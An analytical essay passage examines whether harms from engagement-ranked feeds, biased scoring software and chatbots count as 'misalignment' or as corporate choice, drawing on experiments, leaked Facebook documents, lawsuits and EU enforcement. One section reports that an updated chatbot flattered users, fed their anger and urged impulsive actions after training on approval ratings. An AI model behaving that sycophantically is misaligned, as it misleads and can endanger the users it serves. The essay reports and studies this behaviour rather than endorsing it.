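Switching between the company's ranking and a chronological feed had no detectable effect on polarization, while reranking posts by their content had a small effect. This is probably because recency is also a proxy, and not an obviously better one than engagement. The chronological feeds in Meta's experiment substantially changed what people saw, showing them more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The experiment therefore compared two crude measures, but testing premise 3 requires seeing what happens under a better one.

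The null result still counts against the common claim that engagement ranking is a major cause of partisan hatred in individual users, since three months without it should probably have had a measurable effect. But Milli and colleagues point out that the experiment changed the feeds of only some users, while everyone else, including the people who write posts, kept the engagement-ranked feed. If ranking by engagement leads politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, participants with a chronological feed would still read them.

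Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation for null results. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, they paid people to use one or the other, assigned at random and without X's involvement. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged (by 0.14 SD) and moved toward conservative positions on an index of policy and current events (by 0.12 SD). For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Among the roughly 3,800 who had been using the algorithm, switching it off changed none of these attitudes.

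This seems to be because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, particularly conservative activists, and they keep following them after it is switched off. An experiment that only switches the ranking off would therefore miss its earlier effects. Party identity didn't change in either direction. A summary from the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues shift more easily than deeper loyalties, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

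This is the best evidence here that a ranking can change its users, which is part of Russell's claim. It doesn't support the rest, because nobody measured whether the people who switched became more predictable. It also supports only part of premise 3. The ranking caused the shift in opinion, but the experiment can't show whether this was due to the engagement proxy, some other feature of X's algorithm, or the mix of people who post there. A move toward conservative opinions is also a harm only by some people's standards, and many participants may have been glad of what they learned. Calling it misalignment requires a further premise, perhaps that a feed shouldn't shift political opinions in one direction without its users' agreement.

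The algorithmic feed is X's default, so the people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, were also an unusual group. They may have been more or less easily influenced than the average user.

Piccardi and colleagues came closer to testing a specific fault. Their browser extension found posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes and moved them down for some people and up for others. Feelings toward the other party changed by about 2.1 degrees in ten days. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-run rise in American polarization, which has averaged about 0.6 degrees a year. The effect equals roughly three and a half years of that trend, but the comparison may overstate it, because nobody knows whether a change produced in ten days lasts. According to Milli and colleagues, moving hostile posts down did not reduce how often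 people liked and shared posts.

That result supports premise 3 for hostile political content. The position of these posts in the feed affects how people feel about each other, and the audit of Twitter found that engagement ranking moves such posts up. The two findings fit together well, but they come from studies that define hostility differently, and no single experiment has tested whether engagement weights change people's feelings by moving hostile posts up.

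The 2026 experiment by Stray and colleagues comes closest to retraining a classifier on a better label. They invited researchers to propose new rankings, had expert judges evaluate the entries, and added two designs of their own. Two of the five rankings moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and one of those also moved insults and outrage down. A third replaced some political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable. A fourth showed people posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth added news from credible sources. A browser extension applied these rankings to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, while a control group kept the usual feeds.

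With all five rankings combined, polarization fell very slightly, by 0.027 SD, or about 1.5 degrees on the thermometer gap. Only the ranking that moved insults down and the one that added news had significant effects on their own. The combined effect was statistically significant, but polarization was one of ten main outcomes, and only three of the ten changed. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on well-being, which should make people cautious about blaming engagement ranking for unhappiness.

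Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking itself, because their extension worked only on desktop computers, while people also read these feeds on phones, and because writers had no reason to change what they posted. This expectation is reasonable but untested. Many participants had dropped out by the last survey, which drew 3,739 responses, though those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

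The new rankings slightly improved relations between the parties, but people who had them reported slightly worse experiences on social media than people with the usual feeds. Active time fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit, by 0.37 and 0.20 minutes a day, and rose on X by 0.32 minutes. If this experiment is evidence that the usual ranking is misaligned, the misalignment is with society's interest in less partisan hostility rather than with users' own reported experience.

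## Deciding whether the gap was a mistake or a choice

An experiment can establish that a feed works against its users or the public without revealing whether anyone at the company meant it to. For many critics of the word "misalignment", what the company meant matters most. Their objection can be written as an argument in four steps:

1. A system is misaligned only if it departs from what its maker wanted.
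2. The feed or classifier did what its owner wanted.
3. The harm is therefore the result of a business decision and not of misalignment.
4. Calling it misalignment suggests an engineering error, which hides who made the decision.

This is a reconstruction from three sources. The first two steps come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe. They describe AI safety as preventing accidents that arise from "an unanticipated departure of a system's behavior from designer intent", and they object that this view assumes the designer means well. Sometimes the reward that benefits a system's owner inherently harms other people, and the owner builds the system knowing that.

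One of Raji and Dobbe's examples is the Netflix Prize, a contest in which Netflix released customers' film ratings, with names removed, so that outsiders could improve its recommendations. Customers sued over the exposure of their private records, and Netflix canceled a follow-up contest. Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have given up the extra accuracy so willingly if American law didn't protect video records unusually well. Screen addiction among young people carried less legal risk when Raji and Dobbe wrote, and they saw little sign that it had changed companies' decisions.

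Jessica Dai's essay in The Gradient applies the second step to chatbots. Companies train chatbots on people's preferences between answers, which Dai compares to the focus groups firms have long used to design and market products. She argues that alignment work under commercial pressure often turns into "product development in disguise". If the work succeeds, the company gets what it wanted, a product that pleases customers. Dai doesn't object to selling products, and she thinks most people at OpenAI are sincere.

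The fourth step is closest to Aaron Snoswell's 2023 essay in The Conversation. Snoswell argues that the idea of alignment "positions AI companies as guardians protecting users from rogue AI", when the companies' own systems may do harm. He also argues that treating alignment as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and values count, a decision he would leave to public debate and democratic institutions. Collecting feedback from more users wouldn't satisfy him if it excluded the bigger questions.

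Snoswell and Dai were criticizing research on chatbots and future AI, not responding to someone who calls a news feed misaligned. That person may well be accusing the company. Step 4 is a prediction about how readers understand the word. It could be false even if the other steps are sound, and experiments on wording can test it.

Raji and Dobbe don't accept step 1. They want people to judge accidents by the effects on a wide range of stakeholders as well as by the designers' intent, and they want affected communities to have a real chance to dissent. By that standard, a feed that makes money and harms its users can be misaligned. A critic therefore has to choose between the narrow definition, under which such a feed isn't misaligned, and the wide one, which lets the critic accuse a company of misaligning its feed on purpose, arguably a harsher charge than misaligning it by mistake.

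### Replies to the objection

Sometimes step 2 is false. The maker of the health score that predicted costs said it wanted to find patients with complex needs, but the score ranked many of the sickest patients too low, so it failed the owner as well as the patients. This reply fully answers the objection, but it requires evidence of what the owner wanted, and owners often want several things. For example, a hospital that bought the score partly to save money got some of what it wanted.

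Another reply is that a system can be aligned with its owner and misaligned with its users or the public. Someone who gives this reply rejects step 1 and accepts step 2. They also accept most of step 3, agreeing that the harm came from a business decision, but they think such a decision can produce misalignment. That seems right. If a landlord turns down the heating to save money, his decision makes the building too cold for its tenants.

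However, the reply doesn't refute step 4. "The feed is misaligned with its users" doesn't mention a company, unlike "the company chose a ranking that its users don't want." Writers can keep the word "misaligned" if they also say who set the objective, but the critics' complaint is fair when they don't.

Some people say instead that the firm is the misaligned party. A firm also pursues a measurable target, such as quarterly profit, in place of what people want from it. Dai offers some support for this view, writing that an organization's objectives are distinct from its members' goals. She expects revenue always to be at least one of the aims that shape OpenAI's decisions, however sincere its staff are.

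Anyone who gives this reply accepts almost all of the objection. If the firm is the problem, the software is a faithful tool, and better training won't help while the firm wants the same thing. The reply does at least mention the firm, but it can excuse people in a new way, by implying that the executives were carried along by a target nobody chose. It also has little to do with AI, because a cigarette company can be misaligned with the public in the same sense. An incident coder has to classify the system, not its owner, and this reply provides no reason to call the system misaligned.

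The most useful reply is that an error can become a choice. Suppose the owner of the news app chose comments as a proxy in good faith, thinking that people comment on what they value. A year later, he reads an employee's report showing that most of the comments are insults, and he keeps the ranking anyway. Until then the harm was a mistake, because the ranking wasn't doing what he wanted. After the report it continued by his choice, even though the program hadn't changed.

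On this reply, the objection fails for the first period but holds for the second. This approach is useful because it replaces a dispute about a word with factual questions about what happened and when. It needs care, though, because people can keep a flawed objective without being content with its effects. A hospital, for example, might keep a biased score for a few months because the only alternative is no score at all.

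### Evidence that separates a mistake from a choice

The relevant evidence answers five questions:

- What did people at the company know about the harm?
- When did they know it, and did the people with authority over the objective know too?
- What fix was available?
- What did they expect the fix to cost?
- Did they adopt it, and if so, how soon and how widely?

No single answer is enough to show whether the gap was a mistake or a choice. If a company knows about a harm but has no way to fix it, it can only keep the system running or shut it down. The expected cost of a fix matters because people decide based on estimates. Managers who refuse a fix they expect to cost almost nothing are probably indifferent to the harm, while those who refuse one they expect to be expensive may care about the harm but care about something else more. Both refusals are choices, though the second is easier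 to defend.

Some harms fall between mistake and choice because the company could easily have found out about them but didn't look. In March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as a pedestrian, and the operator who was supposed to watch the road was looking at a phone. Raji and Dobbe recount that federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture" and found that managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did. Nobody chose the death, but calling it a mistake is too kind to managers who could have noticed the danger and seldom checked.

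This kind of neglect is common with feeds because companies measure engagement constantly but have to make a special effort to measure harm. When a company says "we didn't know," the next question should be what it could have learned from data it already had.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, especially among friends and family. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site but make that time more valuable to them.

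Frances Haugen, a former employee, later copied thousands of pages of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that the documents described a points system for measuring these interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with adjustments for the relationship between the people involved. According to the Journal, Facebook also made the change because comments and other interactions had declined during 2017, and some staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

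Facebook received warnings about its new ranking within a year. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that it rewarded divisive posts. Political parties in Europe then told Facebook's researchers that they had changed what they published to suit the algorithm. One party in Poland estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative. An internal memo stated that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

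A partial fix existed by the spring of 2020. The ranking boosted posts that it predicted would be reshared in long chains, and staff had found that removing this boost for civic and health information reduced the spread of false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on such problems, took proposals for wider changes to Zuckerberg. Afterward she told colleagues that he was open to testing this fix more broadly, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

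The Washington Post reported in October 2021 on a smaller fix described in the same documents. From 2017, the ranking counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. By 2019, the company's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight in stages and set it to zero for the angry face in September 2020. People then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and according to one document they were as active on the site as before.

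On this evidence, the gap in January 2018 looks mostly like a mistake. Facebook replaced one proxy with another that it had some reason to think would suit users better, even if it also hoped to reverse a fall in engagement. By 2019 its researchers knew of specific harms. By April 2020 the person with final authority over the ranking had heard about those harms and about a fix that had worked on some topics, and he had limited how much engagement the fix could sacrifice. From that point, keeping the boost for other kinds of posts was a choice. The angry face is a milder case, because someone could reasonably call it a slow correction. The company took a year or more to make a change that turned out not to reduce engagement.

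Stepanov's note also complicates step 2. MSI began as a proxy for worthwhile conversation, but two years later fixes were not allowed to reduce it. If her summary is accurate, the feed did what the company wanted partly because the company had come to want the proxy itself. Both a purely technical account of the failure and one in which the company wanted anger all along would miss this.

Facebook told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades. In October 2021 Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to claim that the company pushes angry content for profit, since advertisers don't want their ads next to it. He repeated that the company made the 2018 change knowing people would spend less time on Facebook.

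The answer about divisions is about what caused them, and experiments in which a chronological feed left polarization unchanged give it some support. But those experiments didn't change writers' incentives, so they couldn't detect the effect the Polish party described. Zuckerberg's argument about advertisers makes it unlikely that the company wanted anger for its own sake. Neither answer addresses the narrower charge that managers learned of a particular harm and declined to apply a particular fix widely.

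The documents are limited evidence. Haugen chose what to copy, a researcher's memo doesn't prove what executives believed, and the Polish figure is a political party's estimate of its own conduct. Even so, the documents give at least partial answers to all five questions, which outsiders can seldom get for a commercial feed.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering model

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 and published two explanations over the following days.

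Part of a chatbot's training rewards it for answers that score well on several signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up because an answer agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Approval was a proxy for helpfulness, and the model moved toward answers that won approval without helping.

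Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but did not test for it when deciding whether to release a model. The company released the update because users in the trial seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

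Most of the evidence suggests the gap was a mistake. Staff had only a vague warning before the release and got clear evidence after it, when users posted examples of the flattery. OpenAI could easily fix the problem by restoring the previous version, and it did so for everyone within days. Because the company didn't want the behavior, the update counts as misaligned even under the narrow definition, and the objection from corporate choice fails at step 2.

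The mistake did involve a smaller choice, however, because when the testers' unease conflicted with figures suggesting that users were pleased, OpenAI went with the figures. This fits Dai's worry that training on preferences is well suited to making a product people like. OpenAI now knows what a signal from thumbs-up buttons can do, so if it released another model with the same fault for the same reason, calling that a mistake would be much less convincing.

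Facebook took years to address the problems with its ranking and OpenAI took days to address those with its chatbot, but this difference doesn't prove that OpenAI had better motives. Anyone could see the chatbot's flattery in a single conversation, while researchers had to study many posts and interview political parties to learn how the ranking affected politics. Restoring an old model was also easy. And most of the record of the April decision comes from OpenAI itself, whereas Facebook's documents became public against its wishes.

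### Negligence and failure to warn in Los Angeles

The first American jury trial over addictive social media design ended in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, a majority of the jurors, but not all, held Meta and YouTube liable. The jury found that the companies were negligent in designing and operating their platforms, knew the platforms could harm minors, and failed to warn users adequately.

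Kaley's lawyers had to prove that the companies were negligent, which did not require showing that either platform was misaligned with anyone. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and a company can be negligent whether it made a mistake or knew exactly what it was doing. The lawyers also had to connect the negligence to her injuries, but Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains that it only had to be a "substantial factor" in them, which is a lower standard than proving that social media caused her illness. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube said that she had watched its short vertical videos for an average of one minute a day.

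The difference between a mistake and a choice affected the damages. Jurors awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and added $3 million to punish the companies, after finding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". In California, malice includes willful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, so a company can act with malice without wanting to hurt anyone. Meta's share of the total was 70% and YouTube's 30%.

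The jury findings listed by CBS News concern careless design, knowledge of possible harm and failure to warn, none of which requires a plan to addict anyone. Some reports made the verdict sound stronger than that. The News International's *‘Addictive by design’* says the jury decided that the companies intentionally built the platforms to be addictive. Kaley's lawyers had argued this, saying that features such as infinite scroll were deliberate.

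The verdict also doesn't prove that Instagram ranked posts by the wrong objective. A 1996 federal law, Section 230, shields internet companies from liability for what other people post, so jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos that Kaley saw. Her lawyers concentrated on endless feeds, videos that play automatically, and notifications. A feed could have all of these features and still rank posts by exactly what users want on reflection.

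Meta and Google asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict, but the judge refused in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta then appealed (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and Google's YouTube did the same a few days later (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

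No second jury had reached a verdict in the Los Angeles series by the end of October. The next two teenagers' cases ended in settlement or withdrawal, and every company in a school district's case settled, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta reaches settlement in Mississippi teen's social media addiction lawsuit*. Meta then settled with both plaintiffs in a trial that was about to begin, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. These were test cases for thousands of similar lawsuits. Bloomberg counted about 9,800 pending personal injury cases against the four largest companies, according to Morris's *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*.

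The largest outcome so far is also a settlement. In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory over harm to teenagers and to change Instagram and Facebook, as The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) reports. Florida rejected the deal as too small. Settlements are weak evidence for or against fault, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. A New Mexico judge's $25 billion penalty against Meta in October concerned a separate issue, statements about privacy and hate speech, and Meta said it would appeal.

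### The European case against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take measures against them. Regulators can enforce it without proving that a company intended harm. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, February 2026) named infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalized recommender as addictive features. The Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users, and that its remedies, such as screen-time tools that people can easily dismiss, did not seem to work.

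These two duties roughly correspond to the five questions about mistake and choice. The duty to assess covers what a company knew and what it could have found out. The Commission said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. A company would already have these figures, so this is an allegation of neglect. The duty to take measures covers the fixes, which must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", so a company can still argue about their cost. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

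On November 6 the European Commission turned to the ranking itself. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators chose to study videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that they analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and that officials attributed the harm to repetition rather than to any one video. The investigators tested the feed without access to the exact algorithm and kept their methods secret so that platforms couldn't prepare for them.

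This finding is very close to a diagnosis of a wrong objective. The Commission objects that the algorithm gives watch time priority over what users choose, so pressing "not interested" may not change the feed. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) reports that the changes the Commission suggests include giving more weight to users' stated preferences and no longer using watch time as a signal for recommendations. A researcher who works on recommender alignment might well have proposed the same changes. But the legal case rests on inadequate assessment and ineffective safeguards, so calling the feed misaligned would not strengthen it.

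A technical diagnosis also didn't stop officials from holding the company responsible. One told journalists that the investigation was "addressing a business model" built mainly on engagement. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, Dittmer (2026) discusses Amnesty International's research on the same feed and likewise describes the rabbit holes as created by design. This is some evidence against step 4, since people who identify a faulty signal can also say who chose it. But it is only one case, and the officials never used the word "misalignment".

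Martin reports that the Commission said TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments. He also cites Bloomberg's account of an internal TikTok review. The review found that TikTok had made changes to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but had withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. According to Bloomberg, that group included a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after the app showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

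The control group proves that TikTok had a possible fix and a reason to think it might be needed. It doesn't prove that the company chose the harm, because withholding a feature from some users is a normal way to learn whether it works. The important dates are when TikTok learned whether the changes helped and when it gave them to everyone else. If it kept withholding them long after it knew they helped, that would be a choice.

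TikTok rejected the November findings as well. In Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*, a spokesperson calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says users have direct control over what they see. A test could settle the dispute over control by having people press "not interested" repeatedly and counting how many similar videos follow. The Commission says its investigators found that the button stops working after a while.

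Regulators are extending the approach to other companies. In July the EU told Meta to change the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram, according to Antena 3's *UE cere TikTok să schimbe algoritmul care recomandă videoclipuri*. In September the Commission proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The history of a company's decisions would then matter less, because a platform that relied solely on those signals would break the law whether it did so by mistake or by choice.

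The TikTok case is unfinished. By November 24 the Commission had accused the company of breaking European rules five times without fining it, Infobae reports. TikTok can examine the evidence, reply in writing and offer changes that might avoid a penalty. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

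## What ethics researchers and affected people gain and lose

Regulators and jurors have held companies responsible for harmful feeds without calling the feeds misaligned, so an ethics researcher needs a reason other than accountability to accept the word. Using it might bring money, technical methods or recognition, but it may also harm other people. For example, calling a lending program misaligned could win a researcher a grant while making the lender look unlucky rather than unfair, which would hurt the applicants the lender rejected.

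### Money, methods and recognition

Governments and companies now fund work labeled alignment. Smart and colleagues mention the Alignment Project, a £15 million program at the UK government's AI Security Institute. If bias counts as misalignment, someone who audits hiring software can argue that such money should cover her work, and a fairness team inside an AI company can argue that the company should give its work higher priority.

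This gain is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The clearest evidence would be a funder that rejected a project on bias and then funded the same project once the applicant called it alignment, but nobody seems to have documented such a case. Dönmez and Falenska's 45 papers that treat alignment as measuring and reducing bias show that researchers can publish this work as alignment, but they might have published just as much of it under "fairness".

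The evidence of a gain in methods is better. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers then used Anthropic's existing technique for training a model on written principles to train one model on the public's list and another on the company's own. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias across nine social dimensions, including disability, race and religion, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. In March 2024 Anthropic reported that it had taken a principle about respect for disability rights from this exercise and added it to the rules for Claude 3. This is a small gain for disabled people, and the company decided which of the public's ideas to adopt.

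When Karvonen and Marks reduced bias in résumé screening, they also used methods that safety researchers have done much to develop, but they called it a fairness problem. In both cases, people benefited from alignment researchers' tools without anyone first having to agree that bias is misalignment.

The tools also have limits. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) object in *Studying People to Study AI* that training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers treats the human "as a training signal instead of the subject of research". Picking the better of two answers doesn't let someone say that a bank shouldn't use the program at all, or explain how a wrong decision affected her.

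Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value research with human participants less than researchers in other disciplines did, and they collaborated across disciplines less often. The respondents came mainly from a conference that brings these disciplines together, so the difference may well be larger among researchers who don't attend such events.

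Calling these harms misalignment could also bring ethics researchers and journalists recognition. ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, the *Gender Shades* tests of facial analysis and the study of the health score all appeared before chatbots made alignment a popular subject. If the biases they found count as misalignment, ethics researchers and journalists were documenting it in deployed products while many safety researchers were still reasoning about hypothetical ones. Gabriel and Ghazavi already give them some of that credit by listing biased systems.

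Such recognition can have drawbacks as well as benefits, because it bases a finding's value on what the finding predicts about later machines. The health score would have harmed sick patients just as badly if nobody had tried to build a superhuman AI.

Critics have also gained influence without accepting the vocabulary. According to Bo and colleagues, safety researchers responded to complaints about their narrow technical focus by broadening the field to include AI governance and "system safety", which examines software together with the people and institutions around it.

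### Absorption into a newer field

Economists, lawyers and housing campaigners were studying unfair lending long before anyone spoke of AI alignment. If a biased loan program is classed as an alignment problem, funders and reporters may start asking alignment researchers about it, most of whom know little about lending.

In a related objection, the linguist Emily Bender argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, although people use it as if it did. She traces how the idea has shaped the way people understand the world, relate to each other and allocate resources. The term was tied to funding from the start, because John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth.

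Her argument extends fairly naturally to "misalignment". Once people regard a loan scorer, a feed and a chatbot as examples of AI, it seems natural to treat their failures as one AI problem and give it to whoever claims expertise in AI.

Systems can share a fault without being alike in other ways. Doctors use the word "infection" for both lungs and teeth, but still send a patient with a bad tooth to a dentist. A health score trained on cost and a feed that gives replies too much weight share a fault, and in both cases engineers can change the objective. Bender's point is a good reason not to use the word "misalignment" to decide who the experts are, but a weaker reason to avoid the word where someone has tested the system and found that fault.

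Bo and colleagues describe a precedent for what can happen when disciplines with different methods combine. Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, began with the quantitative methods of computer science and engineering. Later researchers brought in other approaches, such as qualitative and interpretive work, but their colleagues often sidelined or misread them. Getting that work accepted took deliberate advocacy.

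Bo and colleagues present this as a model that AI safety and ethics could follow. It also shows who would likely bear the burden if the two fields merged. A sociologist who interviews people denied welfare benefits might have to convince a reviewer that interviews count as evidence, while a researcher using a new benchmark would not have to defend that method. Some technical researchers dislike this situation too, and many of those interviewed criticized reducing complicated harms to a single number that a system can optimize.

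### Accountability and the language of safety

In 2024, Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, and the philosopher Émile Torres made a much broader attack on the movement to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do almost any intellectual task. They argue that the movement's ideas have roots in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century, and that that tradition's racism, ableism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement. They also say that the resulting systems harm marginalized groups and centralize power, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability.

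Gebru has similarly complained that people overlook the workers behind AI, many of them poorly paid and in the Global South. She told TIME that many people want to "imagine the machine is sentient and that there are no humans involved", and called this part of an effort to hide what is going on. Blaming a harm on a machine's wrong goals could hide an executive's responsibility in the same way.

The argument from history gives a good reason to look for inherited assumptions, but an idea's origins don't show that a present use of it is wrong. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two leading eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation and regression that auditors now use to detect racial bias. Gebru and Torres can answer that they are also describing attitudes people hold today. That claim needs evidence about the people concerned, and it may be true of some AGI enthusiasts but false of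 an engineer who retrains a hospital's software to predict illness.

Smart and colleagues' claim about accountability doesn't depend on the history, and it is easier to check. The European Parliament's choice of Anthropic's models may be an example. They report that the company's claim of value alignment was enough for governments to accept the models as legally compliant. If so, a marketing term replaced a legal assessment. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how often the substitution happens, and it relies on earlier work by one of the paper's co-authors.

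The same case suggests that critics who refuse to call bias "misalignment" give up a direct reply to companies that sell their models as aligned, a loss they tend to overlook. Such a company has made a claim that outsiders can try to disprove. An auditor who finds that its model rejects qualified applicants because of their race can call the product misaligned, which contradicts the advertising more directly than "biased" would.

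Gebru and Torres end by urging researchers to work on defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a system that supposedly knows everything. The cases of bias give this advice some support. The researchers who studied the health score could show that cost was the wrong label because the product had a stated purpose to compare it with. An auditor can't make that comparison for a general chatbot until somebody chooses a particular use. A defined task makes a fault easier to find, though it didn't prevent the one in the health score.

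### Legal claims and engineering repairs

"Discrimination" is a legal term for something people can sue over. Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, a rejected job applicant can win by proving that the employer intended to discriminate. She can also win without proving intent, by showing that a hiring practice disproportionately excludes a protected group and that the employer can't justify it as necessary for the job. The Supreme Court ruled against a prison system's height and weight requirements on this second ground in 1977.

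"Misalignment" lacks the legal force of "discrimination." A journalist who writes that a hiring program was misaligned, without saying that it discriminated against women, gives readers no hint that the employer may have broken the law or that the women may be owed money. Replacing one word with the other is a serious loss for the people affected, but a journalist can give both the legal accusation and the technical diagnosis: "The program discriminated against women because engineers trained it on past hiring decisions."

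Diagnosing a wrong objective may even help the applicant in court, whether or not anyone there uses the word "misaligned". If the employer shows that its practice is necessary, she can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt. Retraining a program on a better label is one way to find such an alternative.

The worry that people will treat injustice as an engineering fault is harder to answer. The health score's manufacturer tested a new training label that greatly reduced the bias, but a new label does not stop the health system from spending less on Black patients than on equally ill White ones. A hospital that regards the problem as misalignment might consider it solved once the score passes an audit.

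Whether patients lose by this depends on what the hospital would have done otherwise. If its managers would have investigated why Black patients receive less care, the technical diagnosis gives them an excuse to stop early. If they would have done nothing, patients are clearly better off with the improved score.

Engineering repairs can also fail because nobody studied the people they were meant to help. Bo and colleagues give the example of tools that explain an AI system's decisions. Researchers built them assuming that explanations would help people work with the system, but later experiments found that explanations can lead people to rely on it too much and make worse decisions.

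### Experiments on outrage and blame

The claim that responsibility moves from people to software is partly about psychology, and researchers have tested versions of it. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports eight studies. In most of them, participants read about a technology company that hired almost no women because the application screener gave women lower ratings. Some read that the screener was a human resources specialist, and others that it was an algorithm.

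The table gives average answers from four of the studies, on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants judged | People analyzed | Algorithm | Human specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage at the discriminatory actions | 770 | 61 | 73 |
| Outrage at the company, after the discrimination | 458 | 65 | 60 (no significant difference) |
| Negative opinion of the company | 211 | 54 | 60 |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 225 | 49 | 67 |

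People were less outraged by the algorithm's discrimination than by the specialist's, mainly because they thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice. In the study that measured outrage at the actions, they rated the algorithm's prejudice at 59 and the specialist's at 75. Tech workers in Norway showed the same pattern, especially those who said they knew more about AI. A technical explanation might therefore calm people, though the analysis included only 155 workers, who rated their own knowledge.

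The evidence about companies is more mixed. Participants in that study were no less outraged at the company when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. They were angrier from the start at the company that used an algorithm, so the news of discrimination raised their outrage by about 41 points, compared with 49 for the company that used a person. Opinions of the company were only slightly better when it had used an algorithm.

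The gap in legal liability is larger, but participants were judging intentional discrimination. A biased program is arguably weaker evidence of intent than a biased recruiter, so participants may have applied the legal test sensibly. Bigman and colleagues recruited only men for that study because they wanted responses from the group that had not suffered the discrimination.

Another study varied what people knew about the algorithm's makers. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage was 5.52 when the story didn't mention the makers. It rose to 5.83 when the algorithm came from a firm known for hostility to women, almost the same as for a human discriminator (5.85), and fell to 4.96 when the firm was known for treating women well. Information about a program's makers can therefore raise outrage to about the level people feel toward a human discriminator, or reduce it further. Every version that named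 a firm also described its character, so the study can't show the effect of naming a firm alone.

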